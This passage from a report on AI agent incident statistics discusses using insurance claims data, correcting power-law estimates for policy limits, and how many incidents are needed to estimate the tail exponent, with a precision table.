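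Insurers could also pool their claims data. Claims come with a dollar amount, and the prospect of payment gives customers a strong reason to report losses. But the data would leave out uninsured companies and excluded losses. Insurers also may not label claims as involving AI, because most policies that cover agents still don't explicitly include or exclude AI.

Policy limits also hide the size of the largest losses. Suppose the true α is 1, an analyst studies losses above $1 million, and every policy pays at most $5 million. If the analyst treats each payment as the full loss, the estimate of α is about 1.25. Dividing the number of claims below the limit by the sum of ln(payment / $1 million) over all claims brings the estimate back to about 1. But this correction assumes that the power law continues above $5 million, and the payments can't be used to check that.

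The best arrangement is probably to require reports of large incidents, accept voluntary reports of near misses, and use insurance claims to check for missing reports. If insurers and the regulator collect their data separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to make a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both, as with the two lists of blackouts.

### How many incidents are enough

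Since the standard error of α is about α/√n, the precision improves as follows if the estimate is 1.0:

| Incidents above the threshold | 95% range for α | Uncertainty in the forecast at 1,000 times the threshold | Time needed at 40 incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.6 to 1.4 | factor of 250 | 7.5 months |
| 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 | factor of 16 | 2.5 years |
| 400 | 0.9 to 1.1 | factor of 4 | 10 years |
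| 1,600 | 0.95 to 1.05 | factor of 2 | 40 years |

About 100 incidents are enough to price insurance policies with low limits. Forecasting losses a thousand times the threshold takes about 400, and even then the forecast depends on the power law holding for losses that large.

Waiting ten years for 400 incidents would be a mistake, because agents will change too much in that time. Lowering the threshold from $1 million to $100,000 would yield 400 incidents in one year if α is 1 and the power law holds at the lower size, but it would also require ten times as many reports. If the threshold stayed at $1 million and incidents doubled each year from 40, the total would pass 400 in the fourth year, though α might have changed by then.

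These numbers refer to independent incidents of one kind, so accidents and attacks would each need about 400 of their own.
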